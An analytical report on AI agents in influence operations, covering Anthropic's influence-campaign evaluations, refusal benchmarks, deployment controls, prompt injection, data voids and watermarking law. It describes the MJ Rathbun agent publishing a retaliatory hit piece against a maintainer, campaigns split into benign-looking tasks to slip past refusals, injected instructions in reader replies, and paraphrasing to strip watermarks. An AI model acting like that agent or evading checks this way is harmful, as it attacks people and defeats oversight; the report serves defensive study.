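Anthropic compares the scores with two levels of risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it assesses severe risks from its models. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors.

To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run deceptive influence operations from beginning to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and to manipulate someone's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

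If an agent takes over a share p of the work and needs no supervision, the same staff can run 1/(1 − p) times as many campaigns. That is twice as many at 50% automation, ten times as many at 90%, and twenty times as many at 95%. Real gains would be smaller because agents need supervision and some tasks take much longer than others, but automating the last few tasks still expands an operation more than automating the first few.

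The meaning of "10% human oversight" is less clear in practice. Suppose the consultancy's agent takes 1,000 steps during the referendum campaign and the consultant approves 50 of them, which is 5% oversight if measured by steps. If those 50 include the choice of districts, the main arguments and the budget, the consultant is still directing the campaign. A company could therefore put the same operation above or below 10% by changing what it counts.

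Other developers have handled manipulation differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, saying it would address the risk through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures apply however capable the model is, which avoids arguments about where a threshold lies but gives the company less reason to measure whether its models are getting better at running campaigns.

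### From "well below" to "inconclusive"

Anthropic kept the test in its system cards after April but changed the method in July, when it released Claude Opus 5. The new version has three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Each model attempts each scenario eight times at each level. Anthropic reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level, so the later results can't be compared with April's percentages.

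In July, Anthropic judged helpful-only Opus 5 to be well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. In September, it published scores for four models under the new method.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, which put it within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic still classified the result as inconclusive. It accepted that the helpful-only model could carry out the operational work of a campaign, but gave two reasons for doubting that the model had reached the threshold.

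The test appears to be saturated, meaning that the model performs at or near the most the simulation can measure. Opus 5, which Anthropic had called well below autonomous capability, already earned 73% of the available points in one scenario and 81% in the other. That leaves little room on the scale to distinguish levels of capability between "well below" and Tier 2.

The other reason is that Claude models play the people whom the campaign targets, so the simulation can't show whether a real person would come to trust the agent, or would still hold a new belief a month later. A simulated voter might be easier to persuade than a real one because it finds another Claude model's writing unusually convincing, or harder to persuade because it is more alert to manipulation than a tired person scrolling through a feed.

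These are good reasons, but they make the test one-sided. A low score can suggest that a model is below Tier 2, since an agent that can't keep a simulated campaign going is unlikely to manage a real one. But part of the Tier 2 definition depends on real people, so a high score could never establish that a model has reached it, however high the scale went. Anthropic is developing a more realistic evaluation and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime. It could also report the operational and interpersonal parts of the threshold separately. The September results suggest that Mythos 5.1 has met the operational part or come close, but they provide almost no evidence about the interpersonal part, so a single verdict of "inconclusive" understates what Anthropic found.

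The median of the eight scores also leaves out useful information. A malicious actor can restart a failed campaign and keep the best attempt, so the highest score matters too. So does the lowest, because an agent that occasionally exposes the whole network would be risky for a covert operator.

Later in September, Anthropic found that a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 on this test but slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Two models released within a month of each other thus performed near the top of the scale. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, whose system card again has a section on malicious influence campaigns (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

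The operators Anthropic has caught mostly used less capable models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Influence operations might not need the strongest models, or their operators might not yet have had time to switch.

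### Which tasks an ordinary agent refuses

The best-known public tests of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks include disinformation as one kind of harm among many. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, which agents attempt with simulated tools. It scores whether the agent refuses and, if not, how competently it completes the steps. Leading models of the time complied with many of the requests even when the testers did not try to bypass their refusals.

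*OS-Harm* (2025), by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, tests agents on a computer desktop, with 150 tasks that use programs such as an email client and a browser. Some tasks involve a malicious user, others hidden instructions or the agent's own mistakes. The models again complied with many of the malicious requests. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Scoring refusal and competence together is still useful, because an agent that agrees to build a fake newspaper and then fails to register the domain has shown poor judgement but done little harm.

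Anthropic runs a similar test with 112 harmful computer tasks, which cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, the generation and distribution of harmful content, and what Anthropic calls scaled abuse. In the September results for Mythos 5.1, the fully trained model refused 85.71% of the tasks, the same as Mythos 5, and failed to refuse about 16. Opus 5 refused 93.75% and failed to refuse about seven. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards on its live products. It didn't break down the results by type of task, so they don't show how many of the failures would have helped a propagandist.

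Mythos 5.1 refused to run an influence campaign but agreed to roughly one in seven of the tasks in the computer-use test. Both results are plausible, because a request for a whole vote-suppression campaign makes its purpose obvious, while a request to collect profiles or post a batch of messages may look like office work. An actor who split a campaign into such jobs would face conditions closer to those of the computer-use test.

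Neither of Anthropic's tests measures how much safeguards hinder honest campaigns. The influence test contains only forbidden operations, and the computer-use results cover only harmful tasks. For its coding agent, by contrast, Anthropic pairs 61 malicious requests with 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. A political version could ask the agent to run an openly sponsored turnout drive on the same simulated platforms. This would show campaign managers whether the agent refuses to open an account in a party's own name or gives up on legitimate work after an unexplained ban.

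### Refusals after weeks of work

Most refusal tests begin with an empty conversation, but an agent running a campaign accumulates plans, drafts and platform data. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), by Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, tested whether agents still refuse harmful tasks when their input contains a lot of other text. The effect varied greatly by model. With 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1 nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%.

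Long inputs also made the agents less competent. At 100,000 tokens, performance on both harmless and harmful tasks fell by more than half in some models that nominally accept a million tokens or more, so an agent that stops refusing under these conditions may do the work badly. Both models with the large swings are now old, and newer ones handle long inputs better, so deployers shouldn't rely on the exact figures today. The instability is still worth testing for, because better long-context abilities could restore competence without restoring refusals.

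The business that runs the marketing agent could easily check this by asking the agent to invent fifty residents at the start of a session, and again after several weeks' worth of ordinary campaign files. It should also make an honest request at both points, such as asking for a speech for the council candidate, since GPT-4.1 nano's result suggests that a long history can make some models refuse more. If the answers changed, the business could start each task with only the files needed for it. That would reduce distracting text, but it might also remove earlier messages that revealed what the customer was doing.

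### Training a model to write less propaganda

Another possible defence is to change what the model writes when it complies. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose and colleagues gave language models a series of thesis statements and asked them to write propaganda supporting each one. They then counted rhetorical techniques in the articles with their six technique detectors. The detectors averaged an F1 of 0.82 and sometimes flagged plain reporting, so the counts are better for comparing groups of articles than for judging a single one.

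The researchers tried three ways of training a model to produce less propaganda. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred answer in each pair over the rejected one, while comparing its behaviour with a fixed copy of the original model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and preference training in one step and needs no fixed copy. All three significantly reduced propaganda in the output, and ORPO reduced it most.

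ORPO works by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = ln(1 + odds of the rejected answer ÷ odds of the preferred answer)

The odds of an answer are p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the model's average probability per token. Suppose p is 0.5 for an inflammatory article about the mine and 0.2 for a measured one. The odds are 1 and 0.25, so the penalty is ln 5, or about 1.61. If training reverses the two probabilities, the penalty falls to ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Training thus rewards the model both for imitating the measured article and for making the inflammatory one less likely.

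This result is promising for a deployer that fine-tunes its own model, because the training doesn't depend on detecting each bad request. But an actor who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the training or train in the opposite direction. The experiment concerns how models write articles, not how agents open accounts or coordinate posts.

How much this training restricts legitimate political persuasion depends on which answers the trainers mark as rejected, since honest candidates also appeal to fear and patriotism. A safer set of training pairs would mark a signed, one-sided leaflet as preferred and the same arguments attributed to invented residents as rejected. This would teach the model to avoid the deception while leaving people free to argue as emotionally as they like.

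### Simulating a swarm and its audience

Anthropic's test puts one agent in charge of a campaign. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a simulated platform for studying how coordinated groups of agents interact with an audience, with up to 100,000 agents per run. The system records which actor took each action, which members of the simulated population were exposed to it, and how their beliefs changed. Investigators of real campaigns may find the posts and accounts, but they usually have to guess who read the posts and what effect they had.

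The simulation ran campaigns at that scale, and they measurably shifted the population's beliefs. This shows that the simulation works, but it is not evidence about real voters, because the researcher configures the belief variables and the rules for measuring them. For example, if a rule makes each message from an apparently independent neighbour raise a resident's support for the mine by one point on a 100-point scale, ten such messages will raise it by ten points, however people in a real valley would have responded. If the researcher halved the effect of each message, the same ten messages would raise support by only five points.

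The results cover running and tracing campaigns, not how well a defence stops them. But a simulation like this could be very useful for comparing defences, because a researcher can rerun the same campaign and change one thing at a time. For example, one run could limit each customer's agent to 20 posts a day, another could require a person to approve every post, and a third could do neither. The researcher could then use the exposure records to count how many residents each version reached. These counts depend less on assumptions about persuasion than the belief scores do, but they also depend on how realistically the simulated platform distributes posts.

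A fair comparison would let the campaign's agents adapt to each defence, for instance by spreading their posts over more accounts. It would also include a genuine residents' group on the same platform. If a daily limit cut the covert campaign's reach by 60% but the residents' group's by 80%, it would have made the referendum debate worse.

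## Limits on an agent's tools, sources and publishing

A deployer can limit an agent's tools so that it has no way to open a social media account, even if someone persuades the model to try. Limits on tools and publishing still work when the model fails to refuse a request. That makes them a deployer's most dependable protection against an agent that makes a mistake or obeys a stranger, but they don't stop a deployer who wants to produce propaganda.

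### Permissions, approval and records

One example is a genuine newspaper in the lithium valley, the Northern Courier, which has a staff of eight. Its agent reads each new article, drafts posts for the paper's three social media accounts and answers readers' replies.

The agent needs access to published articles and public replies, and a way to submit drafts. It doesn't need reporters' notes, the subscriber list or the advertising account. The newspaper has to enforce these limits in software, because the model may not follow a system prompt that tells it not to open accounts. The limits also have to cover indirect routes. An agent with a general web browser and an email inbox can sign up for an account and read the confirmation code, even if nobody gave it a tool for opening accounts.

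Drafting should be separate from publishing. The agent puts each draft in a queue, and a simple program that isn't a language model holds the publishing passwords. Once an editor approves a draft, that program posts exactly the approved text. If the agent could still edit the text after approval, it could publish something the editor never saw.

Approval takes more staff time than any other control. If the agent drafts 60 posts and 400 replies a day, and an editor needs a minute for each post and half a minute for each reply, reviewing them all takes 260 minutes, more than half a working day. The Courier would probably have an editor review every post before publication, which takes an hour a day, and let the agent answer only routine delivery questions by itself, in fixed wording.

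The costs in this table are rough guesses for a paper of that size.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest permissions | Leaks of reporters' notes, messages to subscribers | Bad posts about published articles | A day or two of setup |
| Approval before publishing | False claims that an editor would recognise | Errors the editor overlooks | An hour a day, and slower posts |
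| Five posts an hour per account, and replies only to people who wrote first | A flood of posts overnight, mass messages to strangers | A single damaging post | Delays on election night unless an editor raises the cap |
| No new accounts, one declared identity | Invented readers who share the paper's view of the mine | Slanted posts under the paper's own name | Almost nothing |
| Review of memory files | A false "fact" from one reader that shapes later posts | False claims the agent reads afresh | About 15 minutes a week |
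| Action logs | Nothing directly, but they help the paper trace and correct bad posts | Harm done before anyone looks | Storage, and care with readers' personal data |

The cap matters most when nobody is monitoring the agent. An agent that posted every 20 seconds from midnight to 8 a.m. would publish 1,440 times, but the cap would limit it to 120 posts across the three accounts.

Memory files are easy to overlook. If a reader claims that the mine's opponents take foreign money and the agent saves this as background, every later session will start from that claim. The agent should propose changes to its memory for an editor to approve, and the paper should keep the old versions. A marketing business may also catch a covert campaign by reviewing its customers' memory files.

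Each log entry should record the model version, the sources the agent read, the draft, who approved the draft and who last changed the agent's limits. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

The small software business that serves the mining consultancy has a harder job, because it needs to restrain its own customer. That customer's approval achieves little as a safeguard, but a ban on opening accounts and a rule of one declared identity per customer would stop the agent from running accounts for forty invented nurses. Such limits also affect honest customers. An agency that runs pages for twelve charities would need an exception, and a party that wants to email 10,000 members on the eve of the vote would hit the cap on recipients. The business could raise the cap for organisations whose identity it has checked, provided it applies the same terms to every side.

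Official guidance supports the general approach. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They also put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A post about a school fair clearly meets that standard, but a post about the referendum may not, because the paper can't recall copies of it after deleting the original.

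*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST, the US standards institute, on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. The paper is a draft for public comment, so it is some way from a tested standard.

There is little evidence that these controls reduce propaganda. An agent without a password clearly can't post, but researchers should measure how often a busy editor approves a false draft after fifty good ones, and whether covert customers move to a less strict service. The agencies themselves refer to evaluation methods that are not yet mature.

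### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the request. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and replied with a link to it (Willison, 2026). It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The dispute wasn't political, but an agent could do the same to a council candidate.

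The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator describing a "social experiment" in which the agent ran on scheduled reminders and blogged about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

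The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. The operator also switched among several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Memory review might have helped. The agent's personality came from a plain-English "soul" file, which included the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learned. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training.

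Outsiders can't verify the operator's story. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out that the operator sent one short instruction.

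In any of these cases, the operator should answer for the post, because they gave the agent a blog and told it not to ask before responding. In practice, Shambaugh got an anonymous explanation, and the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown. Esteban Ponce de León of the research group DFRLab, quoted in RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), warned that agents can give people a "deniability shield", because readers take the output for the AI's own behaviour. A propagandist could order an attack and then blame the agent. To prevent this, a host or platform could require a named person behind each agent and keep the name private unless there is a serious complaint. Dissidents would still have reason to worry about who could demand that name.

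Having a human editor does not guarantee accuracy either. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the technology news site had to withdraw its story about the affair because AI had invented some of the quotes. The Courier's editor therefore has to check a draft against its sources, which takes longer than the minute I allowed for above.

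### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A language model receives its deployer's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can't always tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. A stranger might reply to a Courier post with a paragraph formatted like a note from the editor that tells the agent to announce that the mine has lost its water permit.

Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read, and deployers can filter incoming text for such instructions. Testers measure the remaining weakness as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the hidden instructions. The OS-Harm desktop tests included such attacks, but the models tested are now old. A deployer needs a rate for the model and tools it uses, and should ask how many attempts the testers allowed. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt,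 an attacker who posts 100 independent variations has about a 10% chance that at least one will work.

An attacker can spread propaganda through an agent that reads strangers' text and can publish, whereas stealing data requires an agent that can reach something private. The Courier could separate reading from publishing. One model would read the replies and only choose a label from a fixed list, such as "delivery question" or "possible correction", and the publishing program would send the matching standard answer. An injected instruction could then cause a wrong label but not a false announcement. Readers would get stiffer replies, and anything unusual would have to wait for a person.

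### Planted sources and the Pravda network

A planted source contains false statements but no instructions, so a filter for hidden commands has nothing to detect.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network had grown to 370 sites, 286 of them active, according to *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026), an audit for NewsGuard. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that in NewsGuard's original audit of March 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest.

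Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. They tested four chatbots with 13 prompts they chose, five of them NewsGuard's, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly without endorsing it.

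Several audits from 2026 used quite different questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated theirs automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which half the questions assumed a false story was true. The think tank Demos, whose results appear in InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), tested claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

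| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |
| Demos, via InternetUA | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the claims |
| NPR | 30 questions, six chatbots | About a quarter failed to debunk the story |
| Blachez | 30 English prompts about the Iran war, one chatbot | False claims in 10% of answers to neutral prompts, 60% to leading ones and 80% to requests for propaganda |
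| GDI | 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what someone asking about Ukraine will usually get, while GDI's shows how often answers can repeat false claims on a topic that only propagandists cover. The audits also count differently. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it included a warning. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers counted as repeating one, and Mistral did so in 20%, so about 28% of all Claude's answers and 57% of Mistral's repeated a claim without specifically challenging it.

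### Deliberate planting or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. The 34 answers that cited these sites came almost entirely from narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. If the Pravda network had corrupted the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to a much wider range of questions. This is reasonable evidence against widespread corruption, but 13 English prompts on one day in April 2025 are too few to be conclusive.

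The two explanations are also compatible, as Ridl argues. A propagandist can create a void by inventing an event, because no reliable outlet covers something that didn't happen. For example, Russian state-aligned sites falsely reported that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When GDI asked whether it had, Mistral answered yes in some of its eight attempts and found no evidence for the claim in another.

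A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found a problem that neither explanation covers well. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied 1% of those citations. Most came from overt Russian state media and institutions, and such citations were most common on well-documented topics. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources in Russian. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told voters that a source belonged to a state.

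This is more useful to a deployer than a judgment about Moscow's intentions, because an assistant that performs well in English may need different source rules in Russian even if nobody has planted material for it to find.

### The fabricated story about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The man in the video posed as a former student. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026) reported the next day that the real former student said the man was someone else. Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. A cap on the number of posts would have made no difference, because this one video reached more than 850,000 people in its first day, before X suspended the account that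 had posted it.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the fabricated claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it, citing pages that didn't mention it. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

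The question was awkward because a bare "yes" would have been literally true of the video. A good answer would have started by saying that the accusation came from an unverified video and that no reliable source supported it. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them. The group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle, so AI companies could reasonably have prepared for another one.

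### Remedies for bad sources

The simplest remedy is a list of sites that the agent may not use. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude with 34 matched questions. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 questions without the list and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it, a difference too small to mean anything. Blocking a site doesn't remove the claim if other sites have copied it.

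Blocklists also lag behind new sites. Le Chat cited a fake European news site that had been registered only a day before it published the false story. Even well-known outlets get through. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still offered content from Russian state media under EU sanctions. But a journalist who asks what the Kremlin claims needs Kremlin sources, clearly labelled. And if a blocklist wrongly includes an honest partisan outlet, that outlet disappears from every answer.

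Ranking established sources higher is less drastic. It would probably help most in Russian, where the Latvian study found the worst results. But it puts new and small publishers at a disadvantage, such as a resident whose blog is the first to report a leak at the mine. Good ranking also doesn't ensure good answers. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, yet it repeated the story about Talarico.

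A corroboration rule requires at least two independent sources. The agent has to trace each report to its origin, because one operator can publish the same story on seventy sites. Claude did this well in one answer about Volnoye, noting that every report it could find came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry. But true stories can also begin with a single source, and Khan and colleagues' fact-checking filter blocked some true articles for lack of clear support.

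An assistant can also decline to answer. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This removed the errors but left users with ordinary search results, and NPR found that search engines left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did. Telling the user that reliable information is scarce seems better than not answering, provided the warning comes first. In one of NPR's examples, Meta AI's answer presented a false story as a French magazine's reporting and gave no sign that it might be false until the sixth paragraph.

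The Courier has an easier choice than Google, because its agent doesn't have to answer every question. The paper can restrict the agent to claims in its own published articles, so the agent won't repeat a late accusation against a candidate until a reporter has made some calls to check it and the paper has published it. If the accusation is true, the paper will publish it a few hours later than its rivals.

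## Labels and watermarks on what agents publish

Provenance marks don't stop an agent from publishing. Ordinary reposting removes some kinds, and a simple rewrite removes nearly every text watermark researchers have tested.

### Watermarks in word choice

A language model draws each word from candidates with different probabilities, and a statistical watermark makes some candidates more likely. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding word determine which part of the vocabulary is favoured for each new word. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses settings that favour a quarter of the vocabulary and multiply each favoured word's weight in the draw by about 4.5.

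Suppose the marketing agent has written "The mine will bring" and the next word would be "jobs" 50% of the time, "work" 30% and "employment" 20%. If the watermark favours only "work", the chance of that word rises to about 66%. Readers will see nothing odd in "The mine will bring work".

Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 50 should be favoured by chance, and a count of 80 would occur less than once in 400,000 such texts. A 20-word post with the same share has eight favoured words, compared with the five expected by chance, but about one in ten unmarked posts of that length would also reach eight. Short posts are therefore hard to identify. Sentences with only one natural wording are also hard to identify, because the watermark works by influencing the choice between words.

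Google's SynthID watermark applies the same principle to text by running candidate words through a knockout tournament whose scores depend on the key. In images, it adds a faint pattern to the pixels, which Google designed to survive cropping and compression. Bernard reports that Google uses SynthID in all its generative products, apparently including text, and that OpenAI adds it to generated media. Anthropic plans to watermark Claude's text and offer a detection service, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

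Text watermarks have done poorly in published tests. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a version of Google's SynthID watermark from MarkLLM, an open-source research toolkit. The detector found the mark in only 20% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, including a standard typing-test sentence. Paraphrasing then removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. Google's own detector may do better. But *VOW* (2026), which tested several other watermarks, found that none remained reliably detectable after a language model paraphrased the text, though replacing words with synonyms weakened detection much less.

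### What theory rules out

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that under certain assumptions no watermark can resist a patient attacker. The attacker must be able to tell whether an altered text is as good as the original. They must also be able to make small changes that often preserve quality and, with enough repetition, can lead to almost any good answer.

To remove a watermark, an attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the request. A detector that rarely flags unmarked writing has to let most of those answers pass, so it misses this one too. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

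These assumptions are plausible for a 300-word article about jobs at the mine, but less so for a long technical report, whose quality is hard to judge. The theorem also does not rule out weaker watermarks that survive copying and light editing, which may be enough to catch someone who makes no effort to remove them.

### Signed metadata and visible labels

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The tool that makes an image records its own name, the time and any edits, computes a fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a private key. Software that reads the record can then detect whether someone has changed the image or the record since, but the signature doesn't show that the image's caption is true.

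TechInformed explains that C2PA makes tampering evident, but the metadata can still be removed. A screenshot doesn't copy it, for example. A separate watermark or a fingerprint lookup can sometimes recover the record from a database, if someone stored it there.

Visible labels include a line under a post, a caption in a video and a chatbot's statement that it is not a person. They are the only marks a reader can use without special software.

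| Mark | Who has to cooperate | What commonly removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The developer, and whoever holds the detection key | Paraphrasing or translation, but not copying |
| Image watermark | The developer, and whoever runs the detector | Heavy editing, or redrawing with another model |
| Signed metadata | The tool that makes the file, and every site that handles it | A screenshot, or an upload to a site that discards metadata |
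| Visible label | The publisher, and everyone who reposts | Cropping, or copying only the text |

Platforms are a weak point for signed metadata. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried this metadata to eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*). Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. That same month, Indicator's *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* reported that five platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. Both tests are over a year old, and platforms may have improved since.

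A deployer can also destroy marks by accident. If the marketing agent resizes an image before posting it, the resizing program may discard the signed record. The business should check what its publishing tool uploads. It should also have that tool add any visible label, since an agent that writes its own labels can be persuaded to omit them.

### A missing mark

Suppose 1,000 pictures circulate during the mine referendum, 300 of them AI-generated, and 60 of those still have a mark. Of the 940 unmarked pictures, 240 are AI-generated, or about 26%. Finding no mark therefore lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated from 30% to about 26%, which is almost no reassurance. The tool that made the picture may never have added a mark, as with many open-weight models, or someone may have removed it. The person checking may also miss a mark by using the wrong detector, because one company's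 detector can't necessarily read another's watermark.

A mark can also mislead people into dismissing a real photograph. If a resident photographs a real leak at the dam, the consultancy could make a trivial change to the photograph with an AI editor and cite the resulting mark as proof that the leak is fake. A record that shows whether AI created the picture or only altered it would help, but only if people read beyond the label "AI".

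### The law in December 2026

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell users that they are AI, deepfakes need labels, and AI-generated content needs machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 did not change the substance of these duties. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

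On 10 June, the European Commission published a code of practice that suggests how companies can comply with their mandatory duties. Following the code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a visible label. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) notes that this duty covers only material without human review or editorial control. The Northern Courier is therefore exempt, because its editor approves its agent's posts and its owner is responsible for them. But the consultancy could claim the same exception by appointing a real person as editor of The Valley Observer. The exception is sensible for newspapers, but it shows that AI labels have little to do with hidden sponsorship.

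China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. They require visible labels in specified cases and hidden ones in file metadata. Platforms have to check the metadata and distinguish confirmed, possible and suspected AI content, so unmarked content isn't automatically treated as human-made. A provider can supply material without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must record who received it and keep those records for at least six months. The records would help investigators, but they would also help a government find dissidents.

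California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but the California Legislature delayed it to 2 August. An amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now covers generative AI systems of any size that are publicly accessible in the state, rather than only those with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio where technically feasible, but no longer have to offer users a visible label. The Act doesn't require marks in text, so an agent could publish forty written testimonials from invented nurses without marking them as AI-generated.

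If a developer knows that a licensee has changed a licensed system so that it no longer complies with SB 1000, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Once notified, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But the developer doesn't have to look for such changes, and a licensee that wants to remove marks is unlikely to report itself.

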